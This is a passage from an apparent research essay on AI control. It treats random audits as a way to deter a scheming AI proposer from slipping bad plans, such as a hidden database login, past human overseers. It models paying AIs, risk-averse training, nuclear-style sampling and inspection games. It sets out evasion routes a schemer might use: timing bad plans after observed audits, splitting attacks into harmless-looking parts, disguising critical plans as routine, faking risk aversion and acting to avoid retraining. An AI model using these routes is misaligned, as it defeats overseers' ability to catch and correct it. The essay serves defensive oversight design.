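If auditors recognise half of the bad plans, even 1,000 audits a month would not deter a risk-neutral proposer from seeking a gain of 100. If kL is 3, about 100 audits a month are enough to deter even an unlimited gain. The 20 audits that the overseer can run now would deter a gain of 1. If kL is only 0.1, deterring an unlimited gain requires an exposure probability of about 90 per cent, which these auditors cannot reach.

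Risk aversion therefore helps only if the overseer can impose a real loss on the proposer. If the proposer does not mind shutdown or retraining, L is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent for every value of k. Risk aversion is also unnecessary when the gain is small compared with the loss, because the overseer can then deter even a risk-neutral proposer. It matters most for plans whose gain is far larger than any loss the overseer could impose.

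Even then, some forms of risk aversion are not enough. Suppose the proposer's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, honest work gives it 20, and exposure leaves it with 1. The threshold is 1.6 per cent for a gain of 1, 37 per cent for a gain of 100 and 78 per cent for a gain of a million. A large enough gain can still outweigh the loss because logarithmic utility, though concave, has no upper limit. The threshold also depends on w, so a proposer that grows richer becomes more willing to gamble.

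### Does the size or the probability of a penalty matter more?

Risk aversion strengthens the case for rare audits with heavy penalties. Becker showed that risk-averse offenders respond more to a rise in the penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the probability of conviction. Risk-loving offenders, who prefer a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain, respond more to the rise in probability.

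In Becker's model, the offender keeps the gain even when convicted. Suppose a bad plan brings a gain of 1, and the overseer can either expose it 10 per cent of the time with a loss of 10, or 5 per cent of the time with a loss of 20. The average loss is 1 in both cases, so a risk-neutral proposer has no preference between them. For a risk-averse proposer with k = 0.1, the plan is as bad as a certain loss of 0.6 under the first arrangement and 1.8 under the second. For a risk-loving proposer with k = −0.1, it is as good as a certain gain of 0.35 under the first and 0.56 under the second, so fewer audits and larger penalties would make the bad plan more attractive to that proposer.

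Becker noted that judges and others widely believed the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. If that is true, he argued, offenders must be risk-loving, at least over the range of punishments in use. The economists Michael Block and Vernon Gerety tested this in a 1995 experiment with students and prison inmates. The inmates responded more to the probability of a fine and the students more to its size, as one would expect if the inmates were less averse to risk.

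But people can respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity without being risk-loving. A thief who is caught usually loses the loot, so a higher chance of capture also lowers the chance of keeping it. Suppose a risk-neutral thief gains 10 if he escapes and loses 10 if he is caught, with a 10 per cent chance of capture. The theft is worth 8 on average. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 7, and doubling the chance of capture lowers it to 6. Impatience can have the same result, because it makes longer sentences less of a deterrent. So the evidence on criminals does not settle their attitude to risk, and it reveals even less about an AI system.

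### Paying a proposer to stay honest

An AI company could try to make its systems risk-averse on purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them for their work. An AI with aims of its own would then have something to lose, because it would forfeit the payments if it rebelled and failed.

Suppose an AI believes it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral in resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. A risk-averse AI would accept much less. With k = 0.01 per dollar, even the whole universe has a utility of only 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5.

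The AI also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay as promised. For honest work to be the better choice, the payment must have a utility of at least 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that about $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. They recommend paying much more, in case the AI is less risk-averse or less trusting than its developers believe. If k were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, which they think could still be affordable if the system is very capable.

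No sum is enough to make the deal work unless the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, in which case a modest sum is usually enough. Thornley and MacAskill mention audits as one way to apply the scheme to work that is hard to evaluate, such as AI safety research. They expect a risk-neutral AI to submit bad work despite the audits, because the prize is so large. A risk-averse AI would do good work if it thought payment for it was more likely than either a successful rebellion or payment for bad work.

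Random audits make this condition hard to meet. In the takeover example, the AI fails half the time even if nobody inspects its work. A hidden login in a payments database usually works unless someone finds it. If an audit is the only way it can fail, it succeeds with probability 1 − s. Let p be the chance, in the proposer's judgement, that it will receive a payment of x for honest work, and assume that it gets nothing after exposure. With an unlimited gain, honest work is better when

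p(1 − e^(−kx)) > 1 − s.

The left-hand side is always below p, so the proposer must assign the promised payment a probability above 1 − s. If the exposure probability is 5 per cent, the proposer must be more than 95 per cent sure of receiving the payment. With the present 20 audits a month and a detection rate of one half, it must be more than 99 per cent sure. If it is only 80 per cent sure, the overseer needs more than 400 audits a month, however large the promised payment.

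Above this limit, the overseer can offer less if the proposer trusts the promise more. With k = 0.01 per dollar and an exposure probability of 5 per cent, the overseer has to offer about $456 if the proposer trusts the promise 96 per cent, and about $321 if it trusts it 99 per cent. Less trust is enough if the plan might fail for other reasons. If the login would work only half the time even without audits, and the proposer also lost its payment when the login failed, trust above 47.5 per cent would be enough.

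Deterrence also requires less trust when the gain is smaller. Suppose the login is worth $50 and a proposer that escapes exposure also receives its payment if the overseer keeps the promise. With an exposure probability of 5 per cent and trust of 90 per cent, a payment of about $391 deters the plan.

To earn this trust, Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers actually pay their AIs in both training and deployment, adopt honesty policies, and perhaps set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. They acknowledge that trust will be hard to earn because developers control almost everything an AI sees, and both developers and users are likely to make fake offers. Promises of small payments are easier to believe because they cost the developer little to keep. But a proposer that relied only on the overseer's payment record would have to see about 300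 payments without a default to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the overseer defaults less than 1 per cent of the time. At one payment a day, that would take about ten months.

### Waiting, small thefts and risky honesty

A risk-averse schemer might wait for a safer opportunity. Suppose the overseer audits 10 per cent of plans and auditors recognise half of the bad ones they audit, so a bad plan has a 5 per cent chance of exposure. A proposer with kL = 3.2 then works honestly, even if a bad plan would bring an unlimited gain. But if it later devises a plan that auditors would recognise only one time in ten, the chance of exposure falls to 1 per cent and the plan becomes worthwhile. The overseer would have no warning, because the proposer's record up to then would be honest. A risk-neutral schemer would have gambled sooner and given the overseer a chance to catch it.

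Thornley and MacAskill concede that their proposal would not restrain an AI that is nearly certain of success. They answer that weaker AIs are likely to come first, and that developers could pay these AIs to reveal their aims or help with safety research. Relying on audits to catch schemers that gamble early would also be dangerous, because at an exposure probability of 5 per cent, 19 of every 20 bad plans would succeed.

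Raising the payment also helps, and a small increase can be enough for a risk-averse proposer. If the potential gain is unlimited, deterrence requires a loss of ln(1/s)/k, where s is the probability of exposure. With k at 0.01 per dollar, this is about $300 when s is 5 per cent, $461 when it is 1 per cent and $691 when it is 0.1 per cent. But at 0.1 per cent the proposer would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the promise would be kept, and no payment would deter it if it found a plan that no auditor could recognise.

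A proposer that is too risk-averse may prefer a small theft that is almost certain to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 for cooperation with a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10. An AI with k = 0.01 would cooperate, but a more risk-averse one with k = 0.1 would steal, because $10 gives it 63 per cent of the maximum utility it could get from money. They therefore advise against making AIs as risk-averse as possible.

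Their comparison assumes that the thief gives up the payment. Under random audits, a proposer whose theft goes unnoticed can still be paid, so stealing insures it against a broken promise. With the present 20 audits a month, a bad plan has a 99 per cent chance of escape, the same as in the example. A proposer with k = 0.01 would then steal $10 unless it trusted the promise more than 90 per cent, even if the promised payment were very large. A more risk-averse proposer, with k = 0.1, would need to trust the promise more than 98 per cent. But if the proposer trusted the overseer completely, greater risk aversion would only make it more honest.

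Paying promptly would give the proposer less reason to doubt the promise, but it also leaves the proposer with less to forfeit, because the overseer can't take back money that has already been spent.

A broken promise is only one of the risks of honest work. Suppose the proposer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its developer will retrain it this year however it behaves, and that the hidden login would let it prevent this. If retraining would cost it as much as exposure, honest work carries a 10 per cent chance of losing L. Let r be the chance of such a loss. For an unlimited gain, the threshold becomes

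s > r + (1 − r)e^(−kL).

With kL = 3 and r = 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 5 to about 14.5 per cent, or from 100 to 290 audits a month at a detection rate of one half. If s is below r, the proposer prefers the bad plan even if its only benefit is protection from retraining. In that case, risk aversion makes the proposer harder to deter. A risk that the proposer's choice doesn't affect, such as the organisation going bankrupt, has no such effect under constant absolute risk aversion.

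Thornley and MacAskill consider a related worry, that a risk-averse AI might try to take over to prevent a catastrophe for its own aims. In their example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the AI cooperates and 10 per cent if it rebels with even odds of success. If it cooperates, it has a 51 per cent chance of being paid, and so a 10.2 per cent chance of facing a catastrophe that it could use the money to soften. The AI values this slightly more than the 10-point reduction in risk from rebelling, so it cooperates. But this answer again relies on payment being more likely than successful rebellion. If a bad plan had a 95 per cent chance of success, the proposer would have to be more than 95 per cent confident of being paid to cooperate.

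False alarms also make honest work risky. At an audit rate of 11 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a risk-neutral proposer loses about 0.1 per sound plan on average. For a risk-averse proposer with kL = 3, the same risk is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.6. A risk-averse proposer therefore has much more reason to avoid ambitious plans, and a second audit of each condemned plan is more valuable.

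### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

Developers can train an AI on choices between small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built the RiskAverseOOD benchmark to test this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

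In each test question, a "Cooperate" option offers a high chance of a moderate prize, and a riskier option offers a lower chance of a far larger one. For example, one medium-stakes question offers either an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. Either way, the model loses $70,000 if it does not win. A risk-neutral agent takes the second gamble, while an agent with k = 0.01 per dollar takes the first.

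Before training, the model chose to cooperate in about 2 per cent of the questions with the largest stakes. After training, the rate depended on the training method.

| Method | What it does | "Cooperate" choices at the largest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original model | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions in which the best options are exactly equal | About 70% |
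| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to prefer the risk-averse answer in each pair | 52% |
| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal signals towards risk aversion while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of the model and in models from two other families. They also trained a separate model to score reasoning, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 per cent of pairs. But recognising cautious reasoning is easier than making cautious choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained risk aversion is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

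The remaining 30 per cent matters a great deal to an overseer, because a proposer that was risk-averse about most of its plans could still submit a bad one whenever it was not. The test also measures only what the model says it would choose in a described situation. Qwen3-8B had no hidden aims to protect and lost nothing by giving the answer it had learned in training.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to broaden the trait. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if the description were always in their context. The training used open-ended situations rather than the benchmark's menus of numbered probabilities.

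When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by making the model act through a software tool, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time. The same models trained directly on the benchmark did so between 46 and 57 per cent of the time. But on the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and never took the favourable gamble on the questions that tested for this.

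The training also made all four models more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards to later ones, which could undo the benefit for an overseer. A proposer that planned according to this preference would care less about losing future work, which reduces L. Suppose k is 3/19 and each honest plan is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, L is 19 and kL is 3, so an exposure probability of 5 per cent deters an unlimited gain. If the training lowered the factor to 0.8, L would be only 4 and the overseer would need a probability of about 53 per cent. The questionnaire that Dhoot and colleagues used does not measure a discount factor, so the real effect could be much smaller.

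### Is a schemer likely to be risk-averse?

Tests of existing models give conflicting results about their attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) find in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that newer models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones. In one of their tests, a model chooses between a certain number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble as highly as a certain 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 as highly as 9.49, which is the value the researchers' method assigns to a perfectly risk-neutral chooser. They suggest that newer models calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one.

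Anthropic's recent models are exceptions to the trend towards risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and changes that should not have mattered altered its choices. For instance, presenting all the amounts together instead of separately moved its valuation by about 1.5 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the trend is not an inevitable result of making models more capable.

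Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found instead that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. The models chose between investments described by an average return and a measure of its variability, and had to answer with a single token. The results may differ because a single-token answer left no room for written calculation, or because financial advice in the training data treats variability as something to avoid. How strongly a model preferred an option also changed when the researchers moved an option or added a worse one, so a single measurement would be a poor basis for setting an audit rate.

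Neither test closely resembles an audit. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, whereas a proposer facing 20 audits a month must weigh a roughly 1 per cent chance of a heavy loss. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts when it carries out tasks. A schemer has a further reason to give misleading answers on such tests, because an overseer who believed it was risk-averse might run fewer audits.

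One reason to expect risk aversion is that some possible aims take few resources to satisfy. If a proposer wants only enough computing power to keep one copy of itself running, further resources are worth little to it, so it has no reason to risk what it already has. Thornley and MacAskill also point out that risk aversion is a broad target for training, because an AI could keep many different unwanted aims and still accept a deal, as long as it pursued them cautiously. They think an AI may learn this simple preference before it understands its situation well enough to scheme.

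They accept, however, that an AI that already wants vast resources would try to fake risk aversion during training. Schemers with such aims are also the most dangerous. If a schemer wants as many paperclips as possible, and twice the resources would produce twice as many, it has no reason to be risk-averse about resources. An aim that requires a minimum amount of resources can even make it risk-loving. If it needs 100 units of computing power to copy itself elsewhere, and honest work will never bring it more than 20, it may accept almost any gamble that could bring it 100.

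A schemer could also be cautious about seizing the world but not about a hidden login. Thornley and MacAskill show this with an AI whose risk-aversion coefficient is 0.000001 per dollar. It prefers a 51 per cent chance of a few million dollars to a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe, but it is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. If exposure would cost this AI $1,000, kL is only 0.001, and the overseer has to treat it as risk-neutral.

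The number of plans and copies also matters. An investor who would refuse one favourable but risky bet might accept a hundred independent ones, because their results tend to average out. Likewise, fifty copies of a proposer that share the same aims might each take a gamble that a single copy would refuse. Thornley and MacAskill note that this does not happen under constant absolute risk aversion, where an agent that would refuse each of several independent gambles would also refuse them all together. But a schemer's risk aversion might not take this form.

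An overseer who does not know a schemer's attitude to risk should not reduce audits in the hope that it is risk-averse. With G = 1, L = 19 and a detection rate of one half, deterring a risk-neutral proposer takes 100 audits a month, while deterring one with kL = 3 takes only about 15. Setting the rate at just over 100 therefore leaves a wide margin if the proposer is risk-averse. That rate would still be too low for a risk-loving proposer with k = −0.1, who could be deterred only by about 220 audits a month.

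## How should a small number of audits be spread over many plans?

The overseer's two experts can audit 20 plans a month, which is usually too few to reach the deterrence threshold if every plan is equally likely to be audited. How much their 40 working days achieve depends on how deep each audit goes, when the overseer draws the plans, and which kinds of plan it draws most often.

### How many audits does it take to find one bad plan?

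Suppose for now that an audit exposes every bad plan it examines. If one of the month's 1,000 approved plans is bad, 20 random audits have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If ten are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 18 per cent, and if a hundred are bad, it is about 88 per cent.

Nuclear inspectors do this calculation in reverse. They choose β, the chance they are willing to accept of missing every violation, and work out how many items to check. With n audits of N plans, each bad plan escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all D bad plans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

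n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one bad plan, β is 0.1. If a hundred plans are bad, 23 audits are enough. Ten bad plans require about 206 audits, and a single one requires 900.

The formula slightly overstates the number of audits needed. If the sample misses one bad plan, all n audits fall on the other 999 plans, so the next bad plan is slightly more likely to be audited. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact calculation needs at most three fewer samples in every case that matters for nuclear safeguards. For ten bad plans among 1,000, the exact calculation gives 205 audits instead of 206.

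Imperfect audits make a much bigger difference. If auditors recognise only half of the bad plans they examine, the overseer has to double the sample. A 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten bad plans among 1,000 then requires about 412 audits. If only one plan is bad, no sample gives a 90 per cent chance of finding it, because auditors who examined all 1,000 plans would still miss it half the time.

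### One decisive plan against many small ones

Submitting many bad plans is riskier for the proposer than submitting a single decisive one. Over a year, 20 audits a month with a detection rate of one half have a 70 per cent chance of exposing a proposer that submits ten bad plans a month, but a 1 per cent chance of exposing one that submits a single bad plan all year.

The overseer can influence how many bad plans a proposer needs. Suppose that control of the payments system is worth 100 to the proposer and that exposure costs it 19. If one plan can deliver that control, no audit rate is high enough at a detection rate of one half. But suppose the overseer allows no plan to change more than a tenth of the access rights, and an exposure at any stage undoes the whole attempt. The proposer then needs k = 10 bad plans to escape exposure, which happens with probability (1 − s)^k, and honest work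 is better when

(1 − s)^k < L/(G + L).

If the proposer needs ten plans, this requires an exposure probability of about 17 per cent, or 335 audits a month at a detection rate of one half. If the proposer needs fifty, 3.6 per cent is enough, or 72 audits a month. Two experts could not do that many audits in either case.

Splitting an attack into parts can also help the proposer, because each part may look harmless. If auditors recognise only 10 per cent of the parts they audit, auditing all 1,000 plans would not deter the ten-part attack, and deterring the fifty-part attack would take about 360 audits. Auditors therefore need to see the earlier plans that touched the same system. For example, one plan might let an account read the table of payment records, and another might let the same account send files outside the organisation. Each plan may be reasonable, but together they let someone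 copy the records.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the same problem with stores of nuclear material. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years turning the agency's general objective into numerical estimates and submitted them in 1977. The resulting detection goals specify how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, how soon, with what probability, and with what risk of a false alarm. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what someone would need to make a nuclear weapon.

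For a plant that handles low-enriched uranium, the goal might be a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Suppose the plant stores 1,000 containers with 7.5 kilograms in each. A thief who empties containers has to empty ten to take that much, so inspectors need to check about 259. If each container held 75 kilograms, the thief would need to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to check 950.

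The thief could instead take a tenth of the material from each of a hundred containers. About 30 checks would be enough, but each would have to be precise enough to detect that a tenth was missing. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) therefore treats large defects, which a simple yes-or-no test can find, separately from medium ones, which require measuring the amount. Inspectors can combine a large sample of quick tests with a small sample of precise measurements.

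Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the agency's usual formula assumes all containers hold equal weights, which is generally untrue to some extent. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, the thief takes everything from as few containers as possible, so the number of emptied containers depends on how much each one holds. AI plans vary far more than containers of uranium. If the average plan could give the proposer a tenth of what it wants but one plan could give it everything, the overseer has to calculate with D = 1.

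The agency also considers what inspectors will be able to check later. Spent fuel is difficult to reach once an operator has loaded it into dry storage casks, so the agency requires inspectors to verify it beforehand with a sampling plan that gives a high probability of detection. For the database plan, the equivalent time to audit is before the proposer deletes the old servers and their access logs, because an auditor who arrives afterwards has little to compare the new system with.

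Some inspections are random and made at short notice, so the operator cannot predict when inspectors will come and has too little time after the announcement to return missing material or rewrite the records. At some fuel plants, the operator must also enter its deliveries and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox before it knows whether inspectors will check them. Closing the list of plans before a public draw similarly commits proposers to their plans before they know which ones will be audited. If the list stayed open, a proposer that noticed a two-day delay could guess that its plan was under audit and replace it with a clean one.

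### Fewer deep audits or more shallow ones

The 20 audits take 40 working days. If the experts spent two hours on each plan instead of two days, they could examine 160 plans in the same time.

Avenhaus and Kilgour analyse a similar choice for an inspector responsible for two states. The inspector should concentrate on one state, chosen at random, if each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by more than the one before, and should divide the effort between them if each additional unit adds less.

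If deep audits detect half of the bad plans they examine, 20 of them have a 1 per cent chance of exposing a given bad plan. If two-hour audits detect 10 per cent, 160 of them raise that chance to 1.6 per cent. But if the flaw is subtle and a two-hour audit detects it only 1 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent. Short audits are better only if they detect more than one in 16 of the bad plans they examine.

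The proposer chooses the flaw, so an overseer who announced that all audits would be short would encourage subtle flaws. Deep audits are safer against a capable schemer. Splitting the time equally between 10 deep audits and 80 short ones would expose the cruder plan 1.3 per cent of the time and the subtle plan 0.58 per cent of the time. Using all the time for 20 deep audits would expose the subtle plan more often.

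### Two days and one inspection

The order of the plans starts to matter when the proposer can watch the auditors at work, because it can then choose when to submit its bad plan.

The smallest version of the problem in Dresher's memorandum has two days and one inspection. Each day, the inspector decides whether to use the inspection and the inspectee decides whether to violate, and neither knows the other's choice for that day. The inspectee will violate at most once. It gets 1 if it violates unseen, −1 if the inspector catches it and 0 if it never violates. At the end of the first day, it knows whether the inspector came.

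If the inspector came on the first day, the inspectee can violate safely on the second. If the inspector did not come, he will certainly come on the second day, so the inspectee obeys. Let p be the chance that the inspector comes on the first day. An inspectee who waits gets 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. One who violates on the first day loses 1 with probability p and gains 1 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 1 − 2p. The inspector does best by making these two averages equal, so p = 1/3.

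The inspectee must also be unpredictable. Let v be the chance that it violates on the first day. If the inspector inspects that day, the inspectee averages 1 − 2v, because it loses 1 with probability v and otherwise violates safely the next day. If the inspector waits, the inspectee averages v. The two averages are equal when v = 1/3. Each side therefore acts on the first day with probability 1/3, and the game is worth 1/3 to the inspectee.

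In this equilibrium, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine. The inspectee violates successfully four times in nine, half of them on the first day and half on the second, and obeys on both days the remaining four times. An inspectee who could not see the inspector would do worse. The inspector could choose the day by tossing a coin, so a violation on either day would succeed half the time and be worth zero on average to the inspectee.

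Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish models by whether the inspectee can observe inspections. An operator sees inspectors who visit a plant, but may not know when a remote surveillance system is checking it. An overseer of AI plans can often choose whether the proposer can observe audits, since auditors can work from copies of the plans without telling the proposer which ones.

### Longer games and repeated violations

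The general solution by von Stengel covers any number of periods and inspections. Suppose there are n periods and m inspections, a single violation is worth 1, and a detected one costs b. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, the game is worth

C(n − 1, m)/[C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)]

to the inspectee. For two periods, one inspection and b = 1, this is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. As long as there are fewer inspections than periods, the value is above zero however large b is, because the inspections may run out before the periods do.

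The inspectee in this model can also violate several times, with a different reward each time. A thief of nuclear material might value the last theft most because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the inspectee keeps the rewards from earlier ones. With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, the game is worth 1/2 to an inspectee who plans one violation and 3/4 to one who plans two violations worth 1 each.

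In both cases the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. His best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee has planned or already committed, which is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know what happened while he was away. But von Stengel proves that this independence holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If the overseer shuts a proposer down for any bad plan, large or small, the penalty isn't proportional, and the best schedule may depend on what the proposer has already done.

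The table applies the formula to 1,000 plans, with a gain of 1, a loss of 19 and auditors who recognise every bad plan they examine. It shows what one well-timed bad plan is worth to the proposer.

| Audits a month | Even draw, proposer sees each audit | Von Stengel's schedule, proposer sees each audit | Even draw in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

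In an even draw, the overseer picks a fixed number of plans, and every selection is equally likely. A proposer that sees each audit waits for the last one, then submits its bad plan. This fails only if the last audit falls on the last plan of the month, so raising the number of audits from 20 to 60 hardly changes the proposer's chance of success.

Von Stengel's schedule avoids most of this loss by holding audits in reserve. With 60 audits available, the inspector audits the first plan with a probability of 4.9 per cent, just below the 5 per cent threshold, although he has enough audits for 6 per cent. The reserve makes it unlikely that he will run out before the end of the month. With only 20 audits, no schedule can deter the proposer, but a careful one is almost as good as secrecy.

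### Draws that give nothing away

Secrecy is hard to maintain for long. The proposer may see the auditors' queries in a log, notice which plans start late, or read about past audits in documents it uses for work. Giving each plan an independent chance of an audit works without secrecy. In the two-day game, the inspector could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to inspect. A violation would then be worth zero to the inspectee on either day, even if he had seen the inspector the day before. But the inspector would sometimes have to come on both days and sometimes on neither.

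An overseer can avoid that variation in workload by drawing in batches. If the proposer writes 50 plans each working day, the overseer can close the list in the evening and draw one plan from it at random. Each plan then has a 2 per cent chance of being audited, and the experts get exactly 20 plans in a month of 20 working days. The proposer can never be sure that a plan it is writing will escape an audit.

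If the overseer audits a fixed number of plans per batch, a proposer that controls the batch size can make an audit of a bad plan less likely. It can split its ordinary work into smaller plans on the day it submits the bad one, and doubling the batch size this way halves the bad plan's chance of being audited. The overseer can prevent this by auditing a fixed share of each batch, limiting the number of plans, or giving plans with more permissions a greater chance of being audited.

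Another way to stop a proposer from counting audits is to erase its memory of them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a related problem in which a principal tests an AI before deploying it and cannot punish it. A misaligned AI that can tell tests from real work behaves well in every test and then pursues its own goals in real work. If the principal erases the AI's memory between tasks and makes the tests look like real work, the AI has to behave well some of the time in both.

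How well the AI behaves depends on how much it values being deployed. Suppose that, compared with not being deployed, the AI gains 4 from a bad action in deployment and loses 1 from a good one. A principal that deploys this AI can get good behaviour at most four times in five, because at that rate the AI's average gain from deployment falls to zero.

The principal can get similar results from an AI with a full memory by randomising the number of tests, but only by committing to the random number in advance. Without this commitment, the tests are useless, because the scheme sometimes requires the principal to deploy an AI blindly even though a misaligned one would certainly misbehave.

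The overseer could start a fresh copy of the proposer for each plan, with no record of earlier audits, so that it could not wait for the last audit of the month to pass before misbehaving. The copy could still find traces of past audits in the organisation's files. Chen and colleagues find that, with commitment and enough tests, a principal can still identify misaligned AIs almost perfectly when such leaks give the AI some information about its place in the sequence. They do not claim the same for preventing a deployed AI from misbehaving.

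### Different rates for different kinds of plan

The proposer could gain much more from a hidden step in some approved plans than in others. It might gain almost nothing from one in a plan to rename some files, but a great deal from one in the database plan. If experts audit both kinds of plan at the same rate, they spend most of their time on plans where the proposer has little to gain.

The model by Das and colleagues gives a rule for varying the rate. People report which class they belong to, each class receives a different payment, and an auditor checks some of the reports. If u is what a false report is still worth after allowing for the risk of an audit, the audit probability for a class is

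(pay − u)/penalty.

Using the same u for several classes makes false reports in all of them equally attractive. If liars could gain more in one class than in the others, they would all choose it, and the audits of the other classes would be partly wasted.

One of their simulations has three classes with payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Someone in the lowest class gets 1 by telling the truth, so lying stops being worthwhile when u falls to 1. The rule then gives audit probabilities of 0 for the lowest class, 1/3.5 (29 per cent) for the middle one and 2/4.5 (44 per cent) for the highest. Reports of the lowest class need no audits because nobody gains by falsely claiming the lowest payment.

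As with any deterrence threshold, the auditor should audit at slightly above these rates. In another example, with two classes, the auditor's guaranteed payoff is 0.25 at an audit rate of exactly 25 per cent and almost 1.9 at a rate just above that.

To apply the rule to plans audited before execution, replace the payment with G and the penalty with G + L. Das and colleagues assume that audits never err, and leave imperfect ones to future work, but dividing by the detection rate allows for missed bad plans:

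q = (G − u)/(d(G + L)).

Suppose 900 of the month's plans are routine, 90 are sensitive and 10 are critical, and a bad plan brings a gain of 1, 5 or 15 respectively. The loss is 19 and the detection rate is one half. For each of four arrangements, the table shows the average number of audits in each class and what the most attractive bad plan is worth to the proposer.

| Class | Equal rates, 20 audits | Rule, 20 audits | Rule with five routine audits, 20 in all | Full deterrence |
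|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (900 plans, G = 1) | 18 | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Sensitive (90 plans, G = 5) | 1.8 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 37.5 |
| Critical (10 plans, G = 15) | 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Value of the best bad plan | 14.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0 |

With equal rates, the auditors audit a critical plan about once every five months. Under the rule, they audit about seven of the ten critical plans every month, which reduces the value of the best bad plan from 14.7 to 3.3 without adding audits. If they could do fewer than about six audits a month, every audit would go to a critical plan. Full deterrence takes about 136 audits a month, compared with 882 if every plan were audited at the rate critical plans require.

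### Why no class should go without audits

With 20 audits, the rule leaves routine plans unaudited because a bad one is worth only 1, less than the 3.3 that a bad plan in the other classes is still worth despite the audits. The rule suits people who each file one report and choose the most profitable lie, but a single proposer writes plans in every class and can corrupt as many as it likes. If it knew routine plans went unaudited, it could make all 900 bad and collect 900 a month without risk.

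Five routine audits a month would lower the value of a single bad routine plan only from 1 to 0.94, so it would still be profitable. However, they would stop the proposer from submitting bad routine plans for long. If all 900 routine plans were bad, five audits would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one. But using audits this way would also raise the value of the best bad plan in the other classes from 3.3 to 3.9.

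The proposer might also disguise a critical plan as a routine one. In the model by Das and colleagues, this would gain nothing, because people who report a low class receive only the low payment. But a plan's class is only the overseer's estimate of what the plan could do. A plan that appears to rename files but actually opens the payments system is still worth 15. With five audits among 900 routine plans, its value falls only to 14.9.

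The overseer should classify plans by something the proposer cannot misdescribe, such as the permissions the system enforces while a plan runs. A plan without access to payment records cannot change them, however the proposer describes it. A few random audits of routine plans can test the classification. If an auditor finds a routine plan that could have done serious damage, the overseer should move similar plans to a higher class, even if the proposer made an honest mistake.

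A small number of classes may be enough. When Das and colleagues divided the same population into between 2 and 200 classes, adding classes improved the results quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off. They also found that, under certain conditions, an auditor who adjusts the audit rates after seeing how many people report each class does no better than one who fixes the rates in advance. Their proof assumes a very large population in which no individual affects the totals, so this result may not hold when one proposer writes all the plans.

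### Using the critics' doubts

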